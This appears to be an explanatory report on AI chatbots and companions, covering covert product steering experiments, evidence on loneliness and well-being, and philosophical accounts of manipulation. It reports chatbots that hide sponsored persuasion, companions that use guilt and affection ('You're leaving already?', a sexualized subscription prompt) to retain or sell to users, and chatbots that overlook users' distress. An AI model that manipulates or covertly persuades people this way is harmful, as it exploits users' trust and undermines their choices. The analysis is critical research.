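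Meta uses people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to help select the posts and ads they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. It announced the practice in October 2025, with a start date of December 16. A person who talks to the assistant about hiking might then see an ad for boots. Meta said it would not use certain topics for ads, including health, religion and political views.

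Under both of these policies, the chatbot isn't supposed to promote products, but experiments have mostly tested what happens when it does. *Just Ask for a Table* builds on an earlier test of 23 models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their instructions gently encouraged it. A simple request to put the options in a table stopped this steering in twelve models, though this only helps people who think to ask.

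*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether such steering changes what people choose. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers picked a book from a catalog of about 5,500, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. One book in five was randomly marked as sponsored, so random choices would be sponsored about 20% of the time. Afterward, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and people who noticed no bias scored zero.

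| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

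Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference until the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. With labels, the persuading chatbot's success rate was 5.7 points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had designed the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points, so it may have missed a modest benefit from labels. Even so, more than half of the participants chose a sponsored book after an explicit warning.

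Participants whom the chatbot had persuaded were also about as likely as everyone else to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and about 1 point in the search group. But people are easily talked into a cheap book, and the experiment can't show whether the same methods would persuade someone to take out a mortgage.

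Personalization was one of the chatbot's techniques, but probably not the most important. The chatbot more often presented sponsored books as suited to the individual reader, and the more it did this in a conversation, the more likely the reader was to choose a sponsored book. Sponsored choices were more strongly associated with two other techniques, raising doubts about the unsponsored books and describing them in a dull, cursory way. The chatbot chose its own techniques, so these associations don't prove what caused the sales.

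People seem to dislike the idea of such advertising. In a survey of 48 people reported in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), about 65% called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4% called them acceptable. The sample is small, and the survey was done in April 2025, before ChatGPT had ads. Still, the respondents' worry about hidden ads is consistent with the low detection scores in the book experiment.

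### When a companion does the selling

Suppose the man from earlier sections tells his ship's captain that he can't sleep, and she recommends a brand of herbal tea whose maker has paid for the mention. Figueroa argues in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (2026) that this is worse than an ordinary ad because it breaks the boundary between care and commerce. People confide in companions expecting comfort and trust. A paid recommendation uses what they disclose, and the companion's apparent concern, for a purpose they didn't expect.

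The argument draws on philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that the rules for sharing information depend on the setting. For example, even when a patient is right to tell a doctor something, it may be wrong for the doctor to tell the patient's employer. Figueroa concludes that the law should separate commercial from non-commercial conversations and prohibit undisclosed promotion in non-commercial ones.

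His main example comes from the researcher Claire Boine, who tried Replika in its friendship mode. Within three minutes and sixteen messages, the app told her it missed her and offered to send a selfie. It then showed a blurred, sexually suggestive image and invited her to subscribe to see it clearly.

The man may still have grounds for complaint even though the relationship was commercial from the start. He knows that a company runs the app, and he may pay for it every month. But a patient pays a therapist too, and would be right to object if a drug company were paying for the therapist's sympathetic remarks.

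A better objection is that secret promotion is wrong even without a friendship, as it was in the book experiment, where the chatbot had no relationship with its users. Existing rules on disguised advertising may already cover the secrecy. If companionship adds a further problem, it should remain when the captain openly says that the tea company is paying her makers. The man might still buy the tea to avoid disappointing her, or he might start to doubt every kind thing she has said.

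Either reaction is plausible, but none of these experiments tested how people attached to a companion respond to an ad from it. Labels had only a weak effect in the book experiment, which gives some reason to doubt that disclosure would be enough. The flood-barrier experiment points the other way, since warmth alone made the chatbot less persuasive, but praise and emojis in one short chat are a poor proxy for fondness built over months.

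The boundary is also less clear than the argument implies. People sell kitchenware to their friends at parties, and the man might ask the captain what book he should buy. A ban on undisclosed promotion would allow both, but it might also fail to cover Boine's case, because the invitation to subscribe was visible. The problem there seems to be the use of affection and sexual curiosity to make the sale, which disclosure doesn't remove.

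### Closeness without personalization

The stock-ranking chatbot used personal details to change people's choices without befriending them. For half of the people who received personalized responses, its tone was deliberately flat. Evidence from a longer experiment suggests that people can also grow closer to a chatbot that doesn't personalize its responses.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked people to discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, and 992 completed the study. For one group, the chatbot remembered earlier sessions; for another, it had a profile based on a long survey; for the third, it had no personal information. Participants felt closer to the chatbot over time, but the increase was about the same in all three groups.

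Personalization didn't reliably increase reliance on the chatbot either. After the first session, both personalized groups were less inclined to take its advice than the group without personalization. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember at that point, so its instructions to personalize may be why. People with the memory chatbot made more disclosures in their messages as the sessions went on, although they didn't report being more open. In a separate task after the last session, they also accepted somewhat more of an AI's plausible suggestions. Both results came from exploratory analyses and need repeating.

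Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues that varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. Seeking a relationship had some effect on attachment, but access to past chats had no detectable effect on social or emotional health. This access did make people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend than as a tool, so memory may contribute to companionship in ways that a measure of closeness doesn't capture.

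Five days is a short time to form an attachment, and the researchers assigned both the chatbot and the topics. Someone who has chosen a companion chatbot and confided in it for a year might respond differently when it remembers what they said. For now, the evidence gives regulators reason to treat personalization and companionship separately. People can grow fond of a chatbot that doesn't use their personal data, so limiting the use of that data would do little to address attachment. A financial assistant could also use a customer's salary to steer her toward a particular stock without simulating friendship, so limits on simulated friendship wouldn't cover it.

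## Do AI companions help or harm the people who use them?

Talking to a companion chatbot can make people feel less lonely for a short time. The effect of months of such conversations on their well-being is much less certain, because few studies have lasted that long and most of the evidence of harm comes from comparing heavy users with light ones.

That comparison is hard to interpret. The man who talks to his ship's captain every night might be lonely because he spends his evenings with her instead of with friends, or he might talk to her because he was already lonely, or a divorce might have caused both. A survey would show the same link between use and loneliness in all three cases. Randomized trials avoid this problem, but only for the things researchers assign at random.

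### Relief after a single conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), later published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, reports the best-known experiments on the benefits of AI companions. In one, people rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after spending 15 minutes on an activity.

| Activity | People analyzed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
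|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about 7 points after a conversation with either the chatbot or a stranger. The smaller drop after watching YouTube was not statistically significant. The groups were small, partly because half of the 601 recruits were excluded for failing a comprehension check that many seem to have found confusing. The results were similar when those people were included.

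How much a chatbot relieved loneliness depended on its manner. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues gave the same model three sets of instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points among people who talked to a caring companion and by 2.1 points among those who talked to a formal assistant. It didn't fall at all among those who talked to a chatbot that could only help with tasks like arithmetic and grammar. People felt much more "heard" by the companion, and the researchers think this explains most of the relief.

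A third experiment, which lasted a week, suggests that the relief wears off quickly. One group talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day, while a control group only reported how lonely they were. The companion users' loneliness scores averaged 36.6 just before a chat and 30.7 just after. The control group averaged 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. Before each chat, then, the users were apparently about as lonely as the control group. Temporary relief is still useful, as it is with a painkiller, but this experiment doesn't show that a companion makes people less lonely between conversations.

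### Trials lasting several weeks

Longer trials of companionship have mostly found little lasting benefit. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a trial of 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI friend or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, according to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), so the comparison may have favored the human partners.

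In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to use Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in the quality of their social lives. Only 155 people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a small effect in either direction. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but their scores on a broader questionnaire about their social lives showed no such pattern.

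*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials. For four weeks, 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom chatted with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity directly to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and took a personal interest in the user.

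At first, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people using the warm versions grew sadder about conversations ending and were more interested in having an AI companion in the future. Warmth had no detectable effect on their emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or their social health (loneliness and contact with others). Attachment was strongest with the moderately warm versions, because the warmest one put people off.

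Participants who talked about personal matters also ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics. But the personal conversations may not have hurt them. Compared with people who had chatted only once, those who discussed politics had improved and those who discussed personal matters had stayed about the same. However, the people who chatted once were in a separate study, so this comparison wasn't randomized.

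*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a trial of a well-being app among students at several universities. Students became less lonely over a semester with or without the app, but loneliness fell faster among those who had it. They also reported feeling slightly calmer, although their negative feelings didn't change.

### Chatbots built for therapy

The evidence of benefit is stronger for therapeutic chatbots than for companions. Many therapeutic chatbots are based on cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten studies of depression with 1,301 participants. On average, the chatbots reduced symptoms by 0.40 standard deviations, which would leave the typical chatbot user with milder symptoms than about 65% of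 the comparison group. Eight studies of anxiety showed no significant benefit.

The measured benefit of a therapeutic chatbot depends partly on what researchers compare it with. *The Digital Mirror* highlights a trial by Heinz and colleagues, in which 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either used a generative AI chatbot or joined a waiting list. The chatbot group's symptoms improved more. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* compared a generative AI tool with digital workbooks. The AI group engaged more with the exercises, but after six weeks their symptoms had improved no more than the workbook group's. The exercises may therefore account for much of the benefit in the other trials.

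These results don't transfer easily to products like Replika. Unlike a course of CBT, a companion has no goal, end point or measure of success comparable to symptom improvement, and its maker usually earns more the longer people keep using it.

### What the ChatGPT trial can and cannot show

The most widely discussed evidence of harm comes from a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and 981 of them completed the study. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Participants chose how long to spend beyond the minimum.

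| What varied | Who decided | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Voice or text | Chance | Voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent, after adjusting for time spent |
| Topic | Chance | Personal topics led to slightly more loneliness but less dependence than free choice, after the same adjustment |
| Time spent per day | The participant | Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less social |
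| Using a chatbot at all | Nobody, since everyone used one | Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly |

The warning that chatbots make heavy users lonely is based on the third row, which shows only a correlation. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a bad week could have made someone lonelier and led them to use ChatGPT more. The last row can't show an effect of ChatGPT either, because every group had a chatbot and the changes might be due to the season or the holidays.

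The voice result is also hard to interpret because it adjusts for time spent on the chatbot. People with the expressive voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 4.4 minutes for those using text. The adjustment therefore removes part of the voice's effect, including any harm it caused by keeping people talking.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined the trial with an automated analysis of more than 3 million real conversations. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never showed signs of emotional use, such as seeking support or expressing affection. Only about a tenth of users showed any given sign regularly, and a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most people's emotional use stayed level or declined, but a small group's increased. The researchers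 couldn't tell whether ChatGPT's behavior or events in these users' lives caused the increase.

### Year-long studies and time away from AI

Following the same people for longer can help show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected.

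In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls the possibility that chatbots worsen loneliness the more surprising and important finding. It is also the less certain one because it depends on a single survey question. The paper itself urges caution because the analyses were exploratory.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intense use, companionship or personal disclosure had slightly lower well-being at the end, and spending less time with others in person statistically accounted for most of that link. But the researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, along with final well-being, so unhappiness may have led people to see others less. The heaviest users and the people with the highest well-being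 were also less likely to answer the second survey, and statistical corrections can only partly make up for that.

The study also found that people who used Character.AI intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship a year later, even after accounting for how much they had used it that way before. Some people who come for entertainment may therefore end up using it for companionship without having intended to.

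*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest causal evidence that AI can displace human contact. The experiment randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group ended up about a tenth of a standard deviation less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person, but their mood and broader well-being didn't change significantly. The difference in loneliness was still there among the 442 people who answered a survey two weeks later.

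Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity rather than companionship, and only 3.2% of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead. An assistant can apparently make people a little lonelier even when it isn't acting as a companion, by answering questions they would have asked someone else. But the effect is small, and participants who knew they were giving up AI may have made a special effort to see people.

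### Attachment, compulsive use and grief

Interviews and forum posts show how users experience attachment to AI companions. The review *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* describes research by Skjuve and colleagues, who followed users of a social chatbot over time. Users came to trust the chatbot and tell it more about themselves, much as people do in a developing friendship, and they felt it knew them as individuals.

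Shen and colleagues identified three types of chatbot addiction in the Reddit posts about compulsive use mentioned earlier. In escapist roleplay, people become absorbed in fictional worlds and characters. In the pseudosocial companion type, they rely on the chatbot as a friend or partner. In the epistemic rabbit hole, they keep asking questions because there is always more to find out. The researchers attribute all three to what they call the "AI genie," the ability to get exactly what you want with almost no effort. Posters said their chatbot use conflicted with the rest of their lives and described relapsing after trying to quit. What helped seemed to depend on the type, and replacing the chatbot with another activity may work best for escapist roleplay.

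Only one of the three types is about companionship, and the third could easily involve an ordinary assistant. Shen and colleagues also cite critics who dispute the word "addiction" because they see too little evidence that chatbot use seriously impairs people's lives.

Replika users showed how attached they had become to their AI companions when Luka removed erotic roleplay from the app in February 2023. Some had treated their companion as a romantic partner for years. They wrote on Reddit that it now rejected them or seemed like a different person, and many said they were grieving. Forum moderators posted suicide-prevention resources. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

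These posts show that users' attachment was real and that a software update could hurt them badly. The posts are weaker evidence that having a companion had harmed users, because people also grieve for things that were good for them. Milder attachment can form quickly in people who weren't seeking it. At the end of the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot.

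### Children and teenagers

Researchers know least about minors, the users lawmakers worry about most. The trials described above recruited adults or university students, so none can show how a companion affects a 13-year-old. Yet Zhang and colleagues cite a national survey in which roughly three-quarters of US teens had used an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month.

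The direct evidence on harm is mostly anecdotal. Shen and colleagues cite an analysis by Namvarpour and colleagues of posts on Character.AI's Reddit forum by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. Most had started using the app for emotional support or creative writing, and some had become more attached than they wanted to be. Teenagers who use the app without trouble have less reason to post about it, so the analysis can't show how common such problems are.

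Teenagers may respond differently from adults because they are still learning how to handle disagreement and rejection. A companion that is always agreeable gives them little practice at this, but a shy teenager might gain confidence by using one to rehearse a difficult conversation. No trial has tested which of these effects is larger.

Several young people have died by suicide after long periods of chatbot use, including a 14-year-old who used Character.AI and a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT, and their families have sued the companies. Such cases can reveal serious failures in how a product responded to a child in danger, but not how common such failures are or whether a particular child would have lived without the chatbot.

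### People in crisis

Many people in acute distress talk to chatbots. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this amounts to over a million people a week. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT helped, harmed or didn't affect.

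Some people believe a chatbot helped them through a crisis. In a 2024 survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, about 3% of 1,006 students who used Replika said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. But the survey couldn't include anyone who had died, and people who had quit Replika because it made them feel worse were less likely to take part.

Chatbots can also miss ordinary distress. Fang and colleagues used an AI model to label ChatGPT's replies in their trial. It flagged about 4% of the neutral voice's messages and 3% of the expressive voice's for overlooking a user's distress and failing to suggest contacting another person. The labels are imperfect, and few of these conversations were emergencies. Still, a companion that someone talks to for hours every day would have many chances to make this mistake.

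Randomized trials are unlikely to settle how common severe harm is, because researchers can't ethically assign suicidal people to an unsupervised companion. Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants throughout the trial, a protection that people using an app alone don't have.

### What averages can hide

Suppose a companion makes 990 of 1,000 users less lonely by 1 point on a 100-point scale, and the other 10 lonelier by 50 points. Average loneliness still falls by about half a point, so the product would look mildly beneficial in a trial.

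Rarer harms might not appear in a trial. If researchers follow 1,000 people and none of them comes to severe harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. For a product with ten million users, that would be 30,000 people. Dropouts add to the uncertainty, because people who were doing badly may have been more likely to leave. In the ChatGPT trial, 1,558 of the 2,539 people recruited did not finish.

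Kirk and colleagues looked for such a group by tracking each participant separately. They found that 23% became sadder about conversations ending while liking the chatbot less, which they consider an early sign of dependence. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. Among people who discussed personal matters with a warm version, there was one extra case for every 11 people, compared with those who discussed politics with a cold version. But these figures imply that about a fifth of people who used a cold version also showed the pattern, so much of it may be ordinary fluctuation in people's ratings. The pattern also falls well short of emotional dependence, which is reliance that is hard to reduce and harms other parts of life.

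The scoping review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* concludes that researchers have documented dependence and displacement in some groups of users but have not yet measured how much companions cause either in the population as a whole. It is also unclear who is most at risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from companions. In a large Japanese study cited in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, companion users had higher well-being than non-users, and the difference was greatest among the very lonely. Both results are correlations, and the contrast between them may reflect differences between the countries or the products. If both are right, though, a rule that kept lonely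 people from using companions would protect some of them and deprive others of something that helps.

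## When does influence on feelings and preferences become manipulation?

Philosophers have tried to explain why it seems wrong for a chatbot to draw a sociable woman away from her friends but not to coax a withdrawn woman into seeing hers. Their answers bear on whether AI companions can wrong people in a new way or only in the way a sulking friend already can.

Three messages from the ship's captain help compare these answers. When the man tries to log off, she writes, "You're leaving already?" When he returns the next evening, she writes, "I missed you." On Sunday she writes, "You said you wanted to call your brother today," which is true. Suppose the company kept the first two messages because tests showed that they increased use, and added the third because users had asked for help sticking to their plans.

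### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, argue that manipulation is hidden influence. They imagine someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In one story, her friends keep putting martinis in front of her until she gives in. In another, friends who know she worries about her weight post articles about the calories in alcohol, expecting her to see them, and she decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues count only the second as manipulation, even though it does her good, because she doesn't know anyone is trying to influence her. In the first, she can see what her friends are doing and take it into account.

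An influence can be hidden even when the message is visible. A smoker who sees a frightening picture on a cigarette pack can guess that health officials want him to quit, without knowing the psychology behind it. But if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers, his reasonable guess would be wrong, and Susser and colleagues would call the influence hidden.

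In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) describes manipulation as a way of leading someone astray. He holds that beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to move someone away from these ideals, as the manipulator understands them. In one example, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant. On Gretel's turn, Hansel sulks so that she will give his wishes more weight than they deserve. He doesn't need to deceive her, because she already knows what he wants.

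Nagging and peer pressure are harder to explain this way, since the person who gives in may have no false belief or misplaced emotion. Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), describes his newer theory that manipulation is getting someone to make a mistake. On this theory, giving in to pressure counts as a mistake when the person acts against her own better judgment. It is unclear whether all manipulative pressure involves such a mistake, since someone might sensibly give in to a nagging colleague to get an hour of quiet.

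On Klenk's account in *(Online) Manipulation*, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person might have for it. Klenk first called this careless influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation* he calls it indifference instead, because "carelessness" wrongly suggested laziness, when many manipulators plan carefully. The definition is broad enough to include a parent who will say anything that gets a toddler into the bath. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong.

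Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, doubts that a single definition can cover every case. For law and policy, he proposes a working definition of manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice." Such influence usually involves trickery, but truthfully telling someone that you will be devastated if they miss your birthday party may also be manipulative. Sunstein admits that the definition is slightly too broad, because it would also cover merely talking down to someone.

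### The three messages

None of these authors discusses the captain's messages, but their definitions suggest the following answers.

| Account | "You're leaving already?" | "I missed you" | "You said you wanted to call your brother today" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | Manipulative if he doesn't realize its purpose is to keep him there | Manipulative if he doesn't realize its purpose is to bring him back | Not manipulative |
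| Noggle (1996) | Manipulative if the company thinks his guilt would be unwarranted | Manipulative if the company wants him to believe it and thinks it false | Not manipulative |
| Klenk | Manipulative | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
| Sunstein | Probably manipulative, though mildly | Probably manipulative if he takes it as sincere | Not manipulative |

"You're leaving already?" resembles Hansel's sulk because it makes the captain's apparent disappointment a factor in when the man goes to bed, though Hansel at least has a real preference. Noggle's early account oddly implies that an employee who sincerely believed users ought to feel guilty about leaving would not be manipulating them. Sunstein avoids this result by asking whether the emotion is actually unwarranted, whatever the influencer thinks.

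Sunstein's most useful example for thinking about "I missed you" is a teenager who cries when her mother says she can't come to the school play. The mother learns something she ought to consider if the tears are real, but the girl is manipulating her if they are fake. A friend's "I missed you" can be informative in the same way as real tears. The captain's message is closer to fake tears if the software feels nothing.

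The reminder is harmless only because of why the company sends it. If the company sent it because reminders bring people back to the app, and would have sent flattery if that had worked better, the same true sentence would be manipulative under Klenk's definition. If the company also passed the message off as simple helpfulness, Susser and colleagues would probably agree, as they did about the calorie articles.

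Timing can also turn a true reminder into manipulation. Noggle imagines Jack arguing with his partner, Jill, about whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack expects Jill to give in once she is anxious, so he reminds her that she may lose her job. An investigator therefore can't judge a company's messages by their wording alone, and would need to know how the company chose them and when it sends them.

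### Influence the user can see through

The accounts disagree most when the man knows what the message is for. Suppose he has read about retention tests, recognizes "You're leaving already?" as the result of one, and stays another hour anyway. Susser and colleagues would say that nobody has manipulated him. They would call it coercion if he couldn't have resisted, and otherwise would say that he was simply moved by a bad reason.

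Klenk thinks this is a mistake, and he borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice plans a trip to New York, and her father repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear. She can see what he is doing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another of Klenk's cases, a marketing expert who is about to turn 30 keeps seeing ads for baby products. She knows how the targeting works, yet she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk considers both women manipulated.

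He also argues that if an attempt to influence someone stops being manipulation once that person sees through it, then whether a company manipulates its users depends partly on how observant they are. Users might then seem at fault for failing to notice, and governments would have a reason to teach the public to spot tricks instead of restraining the companies that use them.

Susser and colleagues offer a partial reply by distinguishing manipulation, which has to succeed, from manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A company can engage in a manipulative practice even if one alert user notices it. But that definition doesn't cover a guilt trip so obvious that almost everyone sees through it.

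The e-book experiment gives some support to Klenk's view, because the persuasive chatbot still worked on more than half of the people who saw a warning and labels. If only hidden influence can be manipulative, the labels may have removed the manipulation while changing few people's choices, a conclusion that seems too generous to the seller.

Whether the influence is hidden still matters, because people often know only part of what is happening. The man may know that the company wants him to stay, but not that the captain writes "Everyone leaves, don't they?" to him and not to other users because her notes mention his divorce. Susser and colleagues worry more about manipulation when it is targeted, though they don't think influence has to be targeted to be manipulative. Persistent memory makes this kind of targeting much easier.

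### Can software manipulate without intending to?

A retention test might select "You're leaving already?" from fifty machine-written messages before any employee has read it. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires someone to intend the influence to be hidden, and Noggle's early account requires a manipulator who has a view about what is ideal for the victim. On either account, software can manipulate only if it has intentions or views of its own.

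Some philosophers have already relaxed the requirement of intent for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Marcia Baron, who argues that a person can manipulate by trying to get her way while being reckless about how she does it. Kate Manne describes a woman named Joan who gives extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks neglect her. The gifts are a way of making them feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this.

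The same survey sets out several ways to answer whether software can manipulate people. One could deny that manipulation requires intent, or accept that it does and conclude that software can't manipulate. One could also say that software manipulates in a looser sense, or adopt a definition like Klenk's, which depends on a lack of concern for people's reasons. Another option is to attribute the manipulation to designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it.

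That last option works best for deciding who is responsible. A company that tests for retention has a goal and chooses what to measure. If it never asks why the winning message works, it fits Baron's description of recklessness well. If employees read the message and keep it, they can no longer claim they didn't know. The company can be at fault even if the software isn't a moral agent, just as a butcher is at fault for rigging a scale.

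Sometimes a companion's written instructions show the intent behind its behavior. The forum post *Healthy AI relationships as a microcosm* describes a companion from Elon Musk's company xAI with instructions to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS." Someone wrote or approved those words, so there is no need to ask what the model itself intended.

Whether the man has been manipulated depends a lot on the company's role. Suppose he instead runs a freely available model on his own laptop and writes the captain's character himself, asking for someone who hates to see him go. She writes, "You're leaving already?" He may still lose sleep, but he asked for the behavior and nobody is trying to keep him there for their own benefit, so it is hard to say who has manipulated him.

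The company may also do wrong without manipulating anyone. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that AI companions exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity. Exploitation can be open, as when a shop triples the price of bottled water during a flood. The philosopher Sophie Gibert goes further and argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. If she is correct, regulators could stop looking for a definition of manipulation and ask which rights a companion company has infringed.

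Patricia Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship, which differ between, say, friends and business partners. A friend may plead with you to stay for another drink, but a shop assistant shouldn't look heartbroken every time you head for the door. An AI companion speaks as a friend while serving a company's retention target. This is one of the better philosophical reasons to treat companions as a special case. But people who run romance scams also pose as loving partners for money, so combining intimacy with a financial motive is not new.

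### Does simulated affection deceive someone who knows it is software?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised an early version of this question in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002). He argued that a robot pet can greatly benefit its owner only if the owner mistakes it, at some level, for a creature that cares. Sparrow thought people have a duty to see the world accurately, and that it is wrong to design products that depend on such a delusion. In *Alone Together* (2011), the MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle insisted that simulated feeling is not feeling, and worried that people would come to accept a performance of care as good enough.

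One reply compares social machines to fiction. Raffaele Rodogno, in *Social Robots, Fiction, and Sentimentality* (2016), points out that people can be moved by a story without believing it. Likewise, a man who enjoys talking to a made-up captain needn't be deluded. In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), John Danaher doubts that a machine that consistently acts as if it cares is deceiving anyone, because people also judge one another's feelings by behavior. He worries more about machines that conceal what they are doing, such as a robot that looks away while it keeps recording.

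The comparison with fiction works well while the man is choosing to play along, but less well when the captain sends "I missed you" to his phone during a meeting at work, because novels don't send their readers messages. It also works less well for Character.AI's message about "the love that we shared," because people who are deleting their accounts presumably no longer want to take part in the story.

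Feelings also don't always follow beliefs. Many people are afraid to walk on a glass floor high above the street, even when they know it will hold them. Similarly, the man may feel guilty about logging off without believing that the captain is sad. He has no false belief about her, so it is hard to say that she has deceived him. But his guilt is unwarranted, and on Noggle's account the company has manipulated him if it set out to cause guilt that it considered unwarranted. Telling users that they are talking to software therefore answers the charge of deception better than the charge of manipulation.

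A user who knows that the captain is software can still have false beliefs about her messages. He may think "I missed you" is part of the story when it comes from a campaign to win back inactive users. A general notice that she is an AI wouldn't correct that belief or address Turkle's worry about what people come to want from one another.

### Which changes in what people want are objectionable?

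Influence can't be wrong simply because it changes what people want, or teachers would be as guilty as advertisers. Other people change our desires all the time. A friend gets you into jazz, and a good teacher makes you want to read more. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compared the targets of advertising to a man attacked by demons that make him crave silk shirts one day and kitchenware another.

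One way to tell these changes apart is by their causes. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster calls preferences adaptive when people, without noticing it, stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster contrasts this with learning from experience and with deliberately training oneself to want less. The man's new preference looks adaptive if he stops wanting friends because he has none nearby and the captain is always available, but it looks more like learning if he has tried both and finds that he prefers quiet evenings.

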